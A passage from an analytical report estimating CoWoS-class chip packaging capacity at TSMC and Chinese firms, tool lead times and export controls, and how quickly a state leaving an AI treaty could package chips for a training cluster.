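News since then has been less encouraging. In July, Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and welcomed Intel's competing technology as a way to relieve the shortage. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still in short supply in mid-September. In October, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand remained large and that it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). He was talking about wafers in general, so the remark may apply more to processors than to packaging.

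On 27 October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report that TSMC might charge up to 20% more for CoWoS because capacity was strained and tools were taking longer to arrive. TSMC has not confirmed the report, but it is the clearest evidence from late in the year on whether the gap had closed. It probably had not by the end of the year, because a company that expected spare capacity within months would be unlikely to consider such an increase.

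TSMC has almost 25 construction projects under way worldwide and plans 13 plants in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging over the next few years, according to 张's *台积电法说会*.

A treaty that stopped AI chip production would end the shortage of packaging machines, because toolmakers would lose their biggest source of packaging orders. A state that left the treaty might then get machines more easily than TSMC did, if the toolmakers were still in business and willing to sell.

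### How well the comparison fits a state

TSMC had several advantages over almost any state that might leave a treaty, and a state under sanctions might have none of them. CoWoS had been in volume production since 2012, so each new line could copy one that already worked. TSMC's engineers knew which settings produced good packages, and its suppliers had qualified materials for those packages. Toolmakers gave TSMC priority because it was their largest customer.

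On the July call, Wei said that it takes about five years to learn a new chip technology, try it on test chips, prepare the capacity and begin volume production. He was answering a question about whether rivals could catch up with TSMC, and his estimate was for leading-edge chips. A packaging line goes through the same stages, but five years is probably too long an estimate for an interposer line.

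TSMC took 11 years to get from its first volume production of CoWoS to 8,000 wafers a month, most likely because few customers wanted such an expensive package before the AI boom. This slow growth is therefore not good evidence that CoWoS capacity takes a long time to build.

In other ways, a state could move faster than TSMC. It would not need to earn back the cost of its lines, so it could order tools before it knew how many it needed, pay extra for early delivery and buy spares. It could tolerate a poor yield, and it would probably make only one or two designs, while TSMC has to satisfy many customers. It could also abandon the line once it had packaged enough chips for a cluster.

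A line that packages 2,000 wafers a month would cost about $200 million to $430 million, which is modest for a large government. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, and about 10 to 20% of that, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, will go to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. Dividing by the 60,000 wafers a month added in 2026 gives $100,000 to $213,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. This estimate is crude. It could be too high because the budget covers more than CoWoS and pays for some capacity that opens later, or too low because a small producer would pay more per tool than TSMC does.

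How much time a state would save by ignoring profit depends on whether its position is more like TSMC's in 2023 or in 2026. In 2023, TSMC was still deciding how much capacity the boom justified. Its target for the end of 2024 rose from about 15,000 to 35,000 wafers a month in less than a year, and it roughly met the higher target. Caution about demand seems to have limited expansion more than tools or floor space did, and a state that knew exactly how many chips it wanted could avoid that delay. By 2026, TSMC was building around the clock with a record budget, and more money would probably not have helped much.

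The comparison works best for a state that still has packaging lines running when it withdraws (starting case 1). It already has a process and a workforce, so it could plausibly add a few thousand wafers a month within a year if it can get the tools. A state whose lines are idle but intact (case 2) would first have to bring back staff and requalify the process.

TSMC's figures are of little help in cases 3 and 4, where the lines are gone, because the data start at 8,000 wafers a month, long after TSMC had solved the problems of its first line. Chinese packaging companies are a closer comparison because they have had to develop their own processes with restricted access to foreign technology.

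## What Chinese packaging firms have built and are adding

China's packaging companies can probably process between 4,000 and 17,000 CoWoS-class wafers a month, compared with about 130,000 at TSMC. Most of that capacity belongs to SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微), which went from small trial runs in 2022 to an estimated 2,200 wafers a month in 2024. It is the best available example of a newcomer building a 2.5D line, although it had advantages that many newcomers would lack.

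### How SJ reached volume production

SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, and the packaging company JCET set up SJ as a joint venture in 2014. SJ began by putting solder bumps on other companies' wafers. By 2016 it was doing this for Qualcomm's 14 nm chips, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). The United States added SJ to its Entity List in December 2020, so suppliers need an American licence to sell it controlled goods. SMIC sold its majority stake in 2021.

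SJ launched its multi-chip packaging brand, SmartPoser, in 2019. According to *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (陈 and 李, 2025), a brokerage summary of SJ's prospectus, SJ spent 2022 building the process, verifying it and introducing the first products. Volume production began in 2023.

陈 and 李 give revenue but not monthly 2.5D capacity, which can be roughly estimated from SJ's market share. TrendForce cites an estimate that SJ had about 85% of China's 2.5D market in 2024 and 8% of the world's. TSMC's 2.5D capacity averaged about 25,000 wafers a month that year, or 300,000 for the year. If TSMC had about 90% of the world market, the world total was about 330,000 wafers, and SJ's 8% was about 2,200 a month.

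In 2024, SJ earned 1.96 billion yuan from multi-chip packaging services, mainly 2.5D, or about 74,000 yuan (roughly $10,000) per wafer. The table uses the same price for the other periods. The 2026 revenue figure assumes that packaging services made up the same share of SJ's multi-chip business as a year earlier, and that the rest was engineering fees.

| Period | Revenue from multi-chip packaging services | Implied wafers per month |
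|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52 million yuan | 60 |
| 2023 | 685 million yuan | 770 |
| 2024 | 1,963 million yuan | 2,200 |
| First half of 2025 | 1,686 million yuan | 3,800 |
| First half of 2026 | about 1,730 million yuan | 3,900 |

These wafer counts could easily be wrong by a factor of two. SJ may earn less per wafer than TSMC, because it cut its prices in 2024 to win more business from its main customers and because some customers supply their own silicon interposers. If so, it processes more wafers than the table shows. But its revenue since 2025 includes a cheaper type of stacked package, used in products such as phones, that is not CoWoS-class, so the table could also overstate the count.

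Even so, the growth was fast. Packaging 100,000 H100-equivalents in six months takes about 1,650 wafers a month, and SJ seems to have passed that rate in 2024, about two years after the first trial runs and five years after the launch of SmartPoser.

A state might reach its first trials faster than SJ did. Weak demand may explain part of the gap between 2019 and 2022, because Chinese chip designers who could still buy packaging from TSMC had little reason to try a new supplier. A government that wanted a cluster would provide the demand itself.

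SJ also had a head start because it had run a modern bumping plant for years before it made its first 2.5D package. This puts it close to starting case 3, in which related plants survive but the 2.5D line does not. Its engineers were experienced too. Of the five whose careers 陈 and 李 describe, two came from Amkor's packaging plant in Shanghai and three from SMIC. A state whose engineers had never worked in such plants would probably take longer.

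### What SJ can make

SJ has a counterpart to each of TSMC's three CoWoS variants, but only the silicon-interposer version is in volume production. The table shows the stage SJ reported for each in mid-2026.

| Wiring layer | TSMC's counterpart | Stage at SJ | Reported capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer | CoWoS-S | Large-scale volume production | About three reticles, with ten or more dies |
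| Polymer RDL | CoWoS-R | Small trial runs | Lines and gaps of 2 µm, up to six metal layers |
| Silicon bridges | CoWoS-L | Full process verified | Process developed for six reticles |

SJ also stacks chips directly on top of one another with microbumps, and reports that this process is in large-scale production. It has verified a finer method, hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads without solder. These 3D technologies do not by themselves replace an interposer that connects a processor to HBM.

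SJ tells investors that its silicon-interposer technology is not a generation behind that of the world's leading companies. This is nearly true of interposer size, since TSMC's CoWoS-S goes up to 3.3 reticles, only slightly more than SJ's limit.

But the leading accelerators have mostly moved to silicon bridges, which TSMC has used in volume since 2024 and now offers at 5.5 reticles. SJ finished developing its six-reticle process in the first half of 2026 but has not yet put any bridge package into volume production. That leaves it at least two years behind TSMC in the most commercially important technology.

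The "verified" bridge platform also needs more work before volume production. SJ's list of research projects shows the first generation still in debugging, with electrical and reliability tests to complete. The company plans to spend 559 million yuan on its bridge projects and had spent about 195 million by the end of June.

Even three-reticle silicon interposers may not be routine for SJ. One of its projects, now in trial production, aims to refine the process for interposers of up to two reticles until it is mature enough for volume production. This could just be further improvement of a working process, but it suggests that SJ finds the smaller sizes easier to make well. SJ's yield may therefore be lower than TSMC's even for interposers of the same size.

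Being a generation behind matters much less in a breakout than in the market, because three-reticle packages are large enough to use in a training cluster.

### Slow growth and scarce materials

SJ's multi-chip revenue grew only 2.6% from a year earlier in the first half of 2026, to about 1.83 billion yuan. It had more than doubled in 2024. The company's two older businesses grew faster, with bumping and wafer testing up 13.6% and single-chip wafer-level packaging up 10.6%.

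A lack of packaging tools probably does not explain the slowdown. SJ's construction in progress fell from 2.24 billion to 1.44 billion yuan during those six months, mainly because it finished installing machines and put them into use. Its costs rose faster than its revenue, partly because of depreciation and wages for new capacity. SJ may well have had idle multi-chip capacity by mid-year, although some of these machines serve its older businesses and lower prices could hide some growth in the number of wafers processed.

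盛合晶微 reports strong demand and tight supplies of "core materials" for multi-chip packaging, but does not name the materials. It could mean any of several, and the implications for breakout depend on which ones are scarce.

The scarce material is more likely to be HBM than anything else. The Chinese word SJ uses, 物料, covers bought-in parts as well as raw materials, and it appears in the same discussion in a description of how higher memory chip prices have raised costs for makers of consumer devices. American export controls also restrict HBM sales to China. However, SJ mostly works on chips that its customers provide. A customer short of HBM might place fewer orders, and SJ would then be more likely to report weak orders than scarce materials.

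Silicon interposers could also be in short supply. 陈 and 李 report that customers supply some of the interposers SJ uses, and that such orders made up a larger share of its 2.5D sales in early 2025. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because customers could have other reasons for buying their own, such as a better price or control over the design, and 陈 and 李 mention the practice only to explain why SJ's profit margin rose.

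The phrase could also refer to package substrates, underfill or other specialised supplies. SJ's project to test Chinese-made materials for its silicon-interposer process has reached trial production. The company would have reason to do this even without a shortage, because it has been on the Entity List for almost six years.

If the problem is a shortage of HBM, more packaging lines would not give China more accelerators until it had more memory. A shortage of packaging materials would be more serious for a state trying to restart or expand its lines, because even a large stockpile of processors and HBM would not make up for it. An HBM shortage seems more likely, but SJ's disclosures are not enough to tell which it is.

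### What SJ is adding

SJ is expanding despite the slow sales. 陈 and 李 summarise the two projects described in its prospectus. The larger one would cost 8.4 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and add capacity for 16,000 multi-chip wafers a month, along with bumping for 80,000 wafers. The other would add 3D stacking capacity for 4,000 wafers a month.

The 16,000 figure appears to be four times what SJ now processes. It overstates the planned increase in CoWoS-class capacity because the project also covers the stacked packages used in phones, and 陈 and 李 do not say how SJ will divide the capacity between these and 2.5D packages. Jiangsu province has listed the project among its major projects since 2023, so some of the new lines may already be running.

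The budget is also low for 16,000 CoWoS-class wafers a month. Even with the bumping lines included, it is about $75,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, compared with the rough estimate of $100,000 to $213,000 for TSMC. Construction and some machines may cost less in China, but the simplest explanation is that part of the project will make cheaper packages.

SJ raised about 5 billion yuan when it listed in Shanghai in April 2026, and broke ground on two more plants soon after. One, in its home city of Jiangyin, will cost about 9.8 billion yuan and expand all three of SJ's businesses. The other, in Shanghai, will cost about 10 billion yuan and make 3D stacks. SJ warns investors that it might not get enough orders to fill the new capacity. Companies routinely list such risks, but the recent sales figures make this warning more credible.

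### JCET, Huatian and Huawei

Other Chinese companies have announced a lot of advanced packaging but seem to have sold little 2.5D work so far. If SJ had 85% of China's 2.5D revenue in 2024, its domestic competitors had the other 15%. At SJ's price per wafer, that is only about 400 wafers a month.

JCET, which helped found SJ and now competes with it, has a multi-chip technology called XDFOI. TrendForce relays a report that JCET is speeding up mass production of XDFOI for AI and other high-performance chips. The report doesn't give the number of wafers, which could be anywhere from a few hundred a month to several thousand. JCET has money, customers and experienced staff, so it could probably expand faster than a new company once its process worked.

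The older packaging companies' profit margins also suggest that they aren't doing much 2.5D work, which would probably raise their average. Huajin Securities' *25Q2封测总结* (2025) puts the average gross margin of China's leading packaging companies at 14.9% in the second quarter of 2025. SJ earned 30.6% on multi-chip packaging in the first half of that year. Huatian, one of the largest of the older companies, had among the fastest-improving margins in the second quarter, but that isn't evidence of a working 2.5D line, because a recovery in ordinary packaging could explain it just as well.

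Huawei is harder to assess because it designs China's best-known AI accelerators but does not sell packaging. Market-share estimates based on revenue would miss any packaging line Huawei ran for its own chips, so the figures above could understate China's capacity.

Huawei may also be SJ's biggest customer. SJ does not name that customer, but Huawei is an obvious candidate because of its size. The customer accounted for 74.4% of SJ's revenue in the first half of 2025, up from 40.6% in 2022. That is about 2.4 billion yuan, more than SJ's entire multi-chip revenue for the period, so the customer must also be buying other services. If the customer is Huawei, one chip designer may already control how China uses most of its CoWoS-class capacity, and a government that wanted to redirect that capacity to a single cluster would have few companies to negotiate with.

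### Tongfu and the AMD licence

Tongfu Microelectronics has a permanent licence to packaging technology from AMD. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) traces the licence to 2016, when AMD sold Tongfu's affiliates an 85% stake in its packaging plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, for about $371 million. A Chinese state investment fund provided roughly three quarters of the money.

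According to a Tongfu regulatory filing that Wilcox quotes, the licence is free, non-exclusive and irrevocable, and would remain in force if AMD sold its remaining 15% of the plants. Tongfu's joint ventures can use the technology to serve any customer, but only at the Suzhou and Penang sites, and they cannot transfer it. The licence therefore does not allow Tongfu to use AMD's technology at a new 2.5D plant elsewhere.

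The larger limitation is that AMD could license only its own technology. AMD told American regulators that the licence covered packaging technology it owned and used at its existing plants, which did conventional packaging. It could not have licensed TSMC's CoWoS process, and Wilcox points out that TSMC packages AMD's own MI300X accelerator.

Wilcox argues that the licence still matters because companies have to master substrate work before they can package AI chips. This is right but incomplete. Tongfu's experience with AMD's processors should help with the final steps of a 2.5D line, from substrate mounting onwards, but it is much less useful for the earlier steps.

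Tongfu's use of the licence for other companies' AI chips is also unproven. The 2016 filing's passage on the former AMD plants names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, as an important customer. Wilcox found no later public filing showing that Tongfu used AMD's technology for anyone else. Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, well above SJ's revenue for the whole year. Those purchases show the size of Tongfu's conventional packaging business. The evidence for its 2.5D work is mostly statements, such as Tongfu's claim in March 2026 that it was "actively deploying" chiplets and other leading packaging technologies.

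A state that had left an AI treaty would be unlikely to respect a licence that confined a technique to one building, and Tongfu's engineers could take what they knew to another plant. The plants' locations would matter more than the licence terms, because Malaysia could close the Penang plant or stop its exports. China could therefore count only on Suzhou and Tongfu's other domestic sites.

### A newer company takes a different route

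Jiangsu Silicon Integrity Semiconductor Technology shows how far a company founded in 2020 could get in about five years. It ordered tools for bumping and other packaging work in its first year, reached volume production in 2021, and launched its advanced packaging platform in 2023. Its package with a polymer RDL interposer passed a customer's qualification in 2024 and entered low-volume production.

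The company verified a full silicon-bridge process in October 2025. That year it also received all the machines for a silicon-interposer line and began internal trials. Its total revenue in 2024 was 827 million yuan, less than half of what SJ earned from multi-chip packaging alone.

Silicon Integrity developed its interposers in almost the opposite order to SJ, which started with silicon and is still running small trials of polymer. This is probably because SJ grew out of a chip foundry and used foundry methods from the start, while Silicon Integrity began with packaging. Polymer wiring is closer to what a packaging company already does.

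A state with packaging plants but few suitable chip fabs might therefore do better to start with polymer interposers. If Silicon Integrity's dates are a fair guide, it could have a low-volume line about a year after starting serious development. Those dates may be too optimistic, because they come from the company's own account in a draft share-listing document. "Low-volume" could also mean only a few dozen wafers a month, and the company does not say whether the product that passed qualification contained HBM.

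### China's total capacity

No public count of China's CoWoS-class capacity is as good as the analysts' counts for TSMC, so the estimate has to start from SJ's revenue. The table below uses assumptions for everything except the 18% in the low case, which follows from SJ's 85% market share in 2024.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-class wafers SJ processes per month | 3,000 | 5,000 | 7,800 |
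| Share of SJ's capacity in use | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| SJ's capacity per month | 3,300 | 6,300 | 11,100 |
| Other companies' capacity, relative to SJ's | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| China's total per month | 3,900 | 7,800 | 16,700 |

The low case starts from the 3,900 wafers a month that SJ's 2026 revenue implies and subtracts about a quarter for phone packages and 3D stacks. The high case assumes that SJ earns only half as much per wafer as the world average, which doubles the count. It also assumes that scarce materials leave 30% of SJ's lines idle and that competitors have grown much faster than SJ since 2024. Each of the high case's assumptions is possible, but they are unlikely to all be true. About 8,000 wafers a month is a reasonable central estimate.

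That is about 6% of TSMC's capacity. China's share of the world market has probably fallen since 2024, when SJ alone had 8%. SJ's multi-chip revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 1.8 times its 2024 rate, while TSMC's capacity has grown almost fourfold since the end of 2024.

China's existing capacity is still large relative to the needs of a single cluster. Its lines could start the 9,900 wafers needed for the central case of 100,000 H100-equivalents in about five weeks at the central estimate of capacity, or in eleven weeks at the low estimate. The last packages would be ready about two months later, provided the state had enough processors and HBM. A million H100-equivalents would take about a year of wafer starts at the central estimate.

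Closing SJ's lines would not be enough to prevent this. In the middle column, the other companies together have capacity for about 1,600 wafers a month, almost exactly what the central case needs over six months. Their lines are less proven than SJ's, and some may not yet work at a useful yield. But a treaty that relied on closing packaging lines would have to cover them too, including those still in trials.

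## Which tools a line needs and how long they take to obtain

In late 2026, a commercial buyer could expect to wait six to nine months for most packaging machines and a year or more for those with the longest lead times. A state that had just left an AI treaty might not be able to buy them abroad. But a line that packages chips for one cluster needs so few machines that the state might find most of them within its own borders.

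### The machines and their makers

TechInsights' *Strong Growth Ahead for Wafer Level Packaging Equipment Through 2026* (2025) divides the market for wafer-level packaging tools into lithography, polishing, deposition, etching, cleaning, inspection and wafer bonding. A CoWoS-class line also needs grinders, chip bonders, moulding presses and testers. The table lists the best-known suppliers. "Volume use" means factories run the Chinese machines in ordinary production, though not necessarily for 2.5D packaging.

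| Machine | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Via etcher | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US) | AMEC, NAURA: volume use |
| Metal deposition | Applied Materials (US), Ulvac (Japan) | NAURA: volume use |
| Copper plating | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US), Ebara (Japan) | ACM Research's Shanghai company: volume use |
| Packaging lithography | Canon (Japan), Veeco (US), SUSS (Germany) | SMEE: volume use |
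| Polisher | Applied Materials (US), Ebara (Japan) | Hwatsing: volume use |
| Grinder | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Hwatsing: newer, scale unclear |
| Temporary bonder | EV Group (Austria), SUSS (Germany), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Kingsemi: newer, scale unclear |
| Chip bonder | Besi (Netherlands), ASMPT (Singapore), Hanmi (South Korea) | Several small makers, 2.5D use unclear |
| Wafer moulding press | Towa, Apic Yamada (Japan) | Mostly presses for ordinary packages |
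| Inspection | KLA, Onto (US), Camtek (Israel) | Skyverse: volume use, mostly for coarser work |

The foreign suppliers are spread over at least eight countries, so no single government could cut off a packaging line as the Netherlands can cut off extreme-ultraviolet lithography. The Chinese column is less certain than the foreign one because it relies heavily on companies' product lists, which don't show how well a machine works.

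A silicon interposer requires two kinds of lithography machine. Packaging steppers typically print lines one or two micrometres wide, fine enough for polymer wiring. The 0.8 µm wiring in silicon needs finer tools, but older chip fabs already have them.

### Delivery times in 2026

Reports from the second half of 2026 give quite different delivery times.

| Month | Machines | Delivery time | Source |
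|---|---|---|---|
| July | Packaging tools | At least 7–9 months | Chen |
| August | Ordinary etching and deposition tools | 12 months | TrendForce |
| August | High-end packaging and test tools | More than 18 months | TrendForce |
| August | AMEC's etchers | About 9 months | TrendForce |
| August | Deposition tools from Piotech, a Chinese maker | About 10 months | TrendForce |
| October | Packaging and test tools | 6–8 months | HardverFokusz.hu |

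The July figure comes from Chen's report on TSMC's suppliers. The August figures come from the Chinese industry site ijiwei, as reported in TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026). The TrendForce article also cites a South Korean newspaper's report that a supplier to TSMC now takes six to eight months to deliver some tools, up from three or four.

HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), a Hungarian news story, gives tool lead times of six to eight months. Tom's Hardware gave eight months on the same day, and a Chinese story about TSMC's planned price increase gave six, up from three. The last two cite TrendForce, so the October figures should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

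The gap between nine months and 18 months is harder to explain. "High-end" tools may include a few scarce testers and bonders, while Taiwanese suppliers were probably describing all the machines they sell to TSMC, which gets priority. ijiwei may also have picked the longest waits, because its story was about how foreign delays help Chinese toolmakers. For plating, polishing, moulding and temporary bonding, the general packaging figures are the best available guide.

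A line can't start until its last essential machine arrives, so the longest delivery time determines the earliest start date. If the etchers take 12 months to arrive and everything else takes eight, the state waits 12 months. It could shorten the wait by ordering the slow machines first or borrowing them from another plant.

Waits have lengthened partly because toolmakers are short of parts. Radio-frequency power supplies, which create the plasma inside etchers and many deposition tools, can take up to 24 months to import. Memory and processor fabs are also competing for the same tools. HardverFokusz.hu adds that larger chips and more HBM reduce the number of packages each machine can process per hour, so a packaging company needs more machines for the same output. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that the CoWoS shortage had spread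 to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials.

TSMC was late in deciding its 2027 orders, which worried its suppliers in July and could have caused further delays. By October the waits for tools were so long that TSMC changed how it buys them. Buyers had stopped asking for discounts and cared mainly about delivery dates.

### How many bonders a small line needs

Chip bonders seem likely to be the bottleneck, because they handle every die separately. The number needed is

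bonders = dies to place per month ÷ (working hours per month × dies placed per hour)

A line that processes 1,000 wafers a month, with 14 packages per wafer and ten dies per package, has to place 140,000 dies each month. If each bonder runs for 70% of a 30-day month, or 504 hours, the line has to place about 280 dies an hour.

Bonders for ordinary flip-chip packages commonly place several thousand dies an hour, but makers quote speeds for favourable conditions. Large dies on fine microbumps take longer to align. Some lines also use thermocompression bonding, in which the machine presses and heats each die in place instead of soldering it in an oven. If this takes 15 seconds per die, a machine with one bonding head places 240 an hour. No published speed reliably predicts how a new line would perform on large AI packages, so the table covers a wide range of speeds. The last column is for the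 line that packages 100,000 H100-equivalents in six months.

| Dies placed per hour | Bonders for 1,000 wafers a month | Bonders for 1,650 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 240 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 |
| 50 | 6 | 10 |

Even if bonding is very slow, the line needs ten bonders, plus one or two spares. Mounting the finished modules on substrates adds only 28 placements an hour, which one more bonder could handle.

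Ten thermocompression bonders would be a small share of world production. snmart's *The Packaging Bottleneck*, an investor's blog, relays an estimate by the research firm Yole that sales of these machines came to $542 million in 2025. At an assumed $2 million each, that is about 270 machines, so ten would be under 4% of a year's sales. A state could probably collect that many over several years without attracting much attention. The sales estimate is second-hand and the price is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on either being very accurate.

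Other machines process whole wafers. If a machine works 504 hours a month and the line makes 1,000 wafers a month, it can spend about 30 minutes on each wafer. One grinder, one moulding press and one temporary bonder could be enough if each takes less than 30 minutes per wafer. Lithography and plating tools must work faster because they process the same wafer again for every wiring layer. With 12 visits per wafer, each visit could last only two and a half minutes, so the line might need several of these tools.

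Testing could require more machines than bonding. A line of this size needs about five test positions for every ten minutes of final testing per package. The October story on TSMC's prices reported that Blackwell takes about four times as long to test as Hopper, and that Rubin may take seven times as long. If a Hopper-class chip took ten minutes to test, the line would need 19 positions for Blackwell-class chips and 33 for Rubin-class chips. A state in a hurry could shorten the tests and replace faulty accelerators when they failed in the cluster, although this would waste some of the cluster's time.

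Inspecting the bumps on every die would take a line of this size 37 of the slow, low-cost tools that Gao and colleagues used.

### What the United States and its allies control

The most important American rule for packaging tools, from December 2024, requires a licence to send the items in the first four rows below to China (Federal Register, 2024).

| Item | What the rule covers |
|---|---|
| Via etchers | Tools for holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, with less than 2% variation and an etch rate above 7 µm a minute |
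| Via-reveal etchers | Tools that expose the vias from the back of the wafer, stop at a precise depth and correct for uneven grinding |
| Package design software | Programs that lay out several chips in one package and simulate interference between them |
| HBM | All stacks in production when the rule came out, with a narrow exception for older types |
| Chip bonders, temporary bonders, moulding presses | No new control |

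The via etchers are the most relevant to an interposer. Gao and colleagues' test interposer had vias 10 µm wide and 100 µm deep, exactly at the rule's depth limit. But the rule covers only etchers that are also fast and uniform, because the Commerce Department wanted to restrict high-volume production without restricting older processes.

A small line could do without that speed. At 7 µm a minute, a 100 µm via takes about 14 minutes to etch. An etcher half as fast takes 29 minutes, which just fits the 30 minutes available per wafer on a 1,000-wafer line. Loading adds time, so the line might need a second chamber. The control on via etchers would therefore slow a company competing with TSMC much more than a state making chips for one cluster.

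The rule also restricts foreign-made tools. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, explains that a tool can fall under American jurisdiction if it contains a single chip made with American equipment. In practice this could be almost any tool. The rule exempts 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union, but not South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan or Israel. Several of those five are important suppliers of packaging machines.

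For most Chinese buyers, the foreign-tool rule covers only listed types of equipment, so it probably does not cover a South Korean chip bonder. The rule for certain blacklisted companies is broader. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), it covers most of category 3B991, an older and wider group of chip-making equipment. That group may include some assembly machines.

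The 2023 export controls in Japan and the Netherlands focused on tools for making advanced chips, such as lithography scanners and deposition machines, and did not single out chip bonders, grinders or moulding presses. Either government may have added packaging tools since then, so an analyst would need to check the current control lists.

The American rule adds only one packaging input, HBM, and does not mention underfill or moulding compound. Japan could exert more control over materials because one Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes almost all of the insulating film in high-end package substrates.

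Congress has considered going further with the *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill to align allied controls with American ones. Its findings name AMEC and NAURA alongside Chinese chipmakers. The bill would end foreign tool exports, servicing and technical support to all plants run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). None of these companies mainly does packaging, though Huawei or SMIC could run a packaging line.

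The bill mainly targets lithography and equipment suppliers such as ASML, Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. An early version would also have imposed a blanket ban on tools for cryogenic etching, which cuts deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. TrendForce links this technique to advanced packaging. Lawmakers removed the blanket ban while the bill was still in committee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

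### Why packaging has faced fewer controls

The first American controls targeted advanced chip fabs. The 2023 update describes the 2022 measures as covering equipment essential to producing such chips (Federal Register, 2023). The update's definition of "production" excludes assembly, testing and packaging that do not change the chip's technology level, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*. The rule could therefore bar an American engineer from helping a Chinese 7 nm fab, but not from helping a plant that packaged the fab's chips.

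Packaging machines are also hard to control in practice because they have many suppliers and many harmless uses. A control broad enough to stop AI packaging would affect the production of phones and cars as well. Asia Times argues that China's large market share and sophisticated technology make its packaging industry "relatively immune" to American restrictions.

The 2024 US export rule restricted tools for making vias throughout China, partly because HBM also needs vias. It also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending a Chinese company any listed American item for building many types of chip-making equipment. The Commerce Department dropped wording that had limited this requirement to equipment for chip fabrication, explaining that buyers could divert parts supposedly meant for packaging machines.

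Location can also bring a packaging plant under the stricter rules. If a building is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips, exporters have to treat both as a single facility unless they can show that the connected building is not involved in making those chips. A packaging hall joined to an advanced fab by a corridor might therefore lose its more lenient treatment.

Chinese companies can still buy some equipment despite these rules. The government can approve some via etchers case by case, and some buyers evade the controls. CSIS cites industry sources as saying that SMIC, Huawei and other Chinese companies had used shell companies to keep buying American equipment. SJ Semiconductor has been on the Entity List since 2020 and still built China's largest 2.5D business. Its growth is better evidence than the rules' wording that controls have not stopped Chinese packaging, but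 it doesn't show how much faster SJ would have grown without them.

### Supply after withdrawal

A withdrawing state would probably face stricter controls than today's. Other governments could stop deliveries of every packaging machine, including bonders and moulding presses, so an order that normally takes eight months might never arrive. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already requires council consent for transfers of AI chip-making tools.

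Machines the state already owned could also stop working if they need periodic software licence keys and the supplier cannot renew them. The 2024 rule treats a key like the machine it unlocks. If a company is added to the Entity List, its supplier may therefore need government permission to renew a key, even for equipment the company has used for years. The rule also warns suppliers to investigate before servicing a tool altered for a more advanced use.

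A plant can keep running after it loses foreign service. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, after the October 2022 export controls. By August 2026, TrendForce reported that YMTC was building the third phase of its fab. But YMTC had several years to adapt, and it did not face a complete embargo. A packaging line would have less time to adapt, though it might only need to run for six months. A modest stock of grinding wheels, polishing pads, seals and spare circuit boards could last that long.

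The state would have three sources of machines:

- **Domestic toolmakers.** AMEC and Piotech were already delivering in nine to ten months. A government could put its packaging line ahead of other customers. CXMT's planned memory expansion this year implies 35 to 43 billion yuan of equipment purchases, while a 2,000-wafer packaging line would cost roughly 1.4 to 3 billion at the earlier estimate of TSMC's costs. However, Chinese machines may contain imported parts, and the 24-month wait for foreign power supplies suggests that some of their makers depend on them. Under an embargo, deliveries could slow sharply once those parts ran out.
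- **Stored machines.** These avoid the manufacturing delay, but seals age and software licences expire. A state would also have to store the right set, since nine of the ten machine types in the table would not make a working line.
- **Other production lines.** Older fabs and bumping plants could supply many of the tools for wiring and bumps. HBM factories are the best source of the rest, because they etch vias, bond wafers to carriers, thin them and stack dies on microbumps.

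Taking machines from an HBM factory would reduce the state's supply of memory, so doing this makes most sense for a state with a large stockpile of HBM. If a treaty removed packaging lines but left HBM plants in place, many of the tools that are hardest to replace would stay in the country. They might need new parts or settings to work on a 2.5D packaging line, since an HBM line bonds small memory dies and a 2.5D line also has to bond large processors.

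### Where domestic substitutes are weakest

China, the state most likely to make its own packaging tools, seems to be weakest in temporary bonders, precision grinders, presses that mould whole wafers, and chip bonders accurate enough for microbumps. It is also weak in high-end inspection, but a line can run with less inspection if the state accepts more failures.

The evidence for this ranking is only moderate. Foreign companies dominate all of these markets, which shows that customers prefer their machines when they have a choice, but the Chinese alternatives might still be able to do the work, especially for a state that would accept a 50% yield. A Chinese 2.5D line in volume production with only domestic machines would be a convincing test, but neither SJ nor its rivals have publicly shown one.

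The evidence that China could replace foreign tools is stronger for etchers and deposition tools. AMEC and Piotech have commercial delivery times and established customers. But by ijiwei's figures, Chinese suppliers met only about 23% of the country's demand for chip-making equipment. That share covers all fabs, including the most advanced, so it probably understates what Chinese suppliers could provide for packaging, which is coarser work.

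A country without toolmakers like China's might have no domestic source for half the machines in the table, and would have to rely on those it had stored or could take from existing plants. A small line may have only one grinder or temporary bonder, so production would stop if that machine broke and nobody could repair it.

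## How long a new plant or a converted one takes

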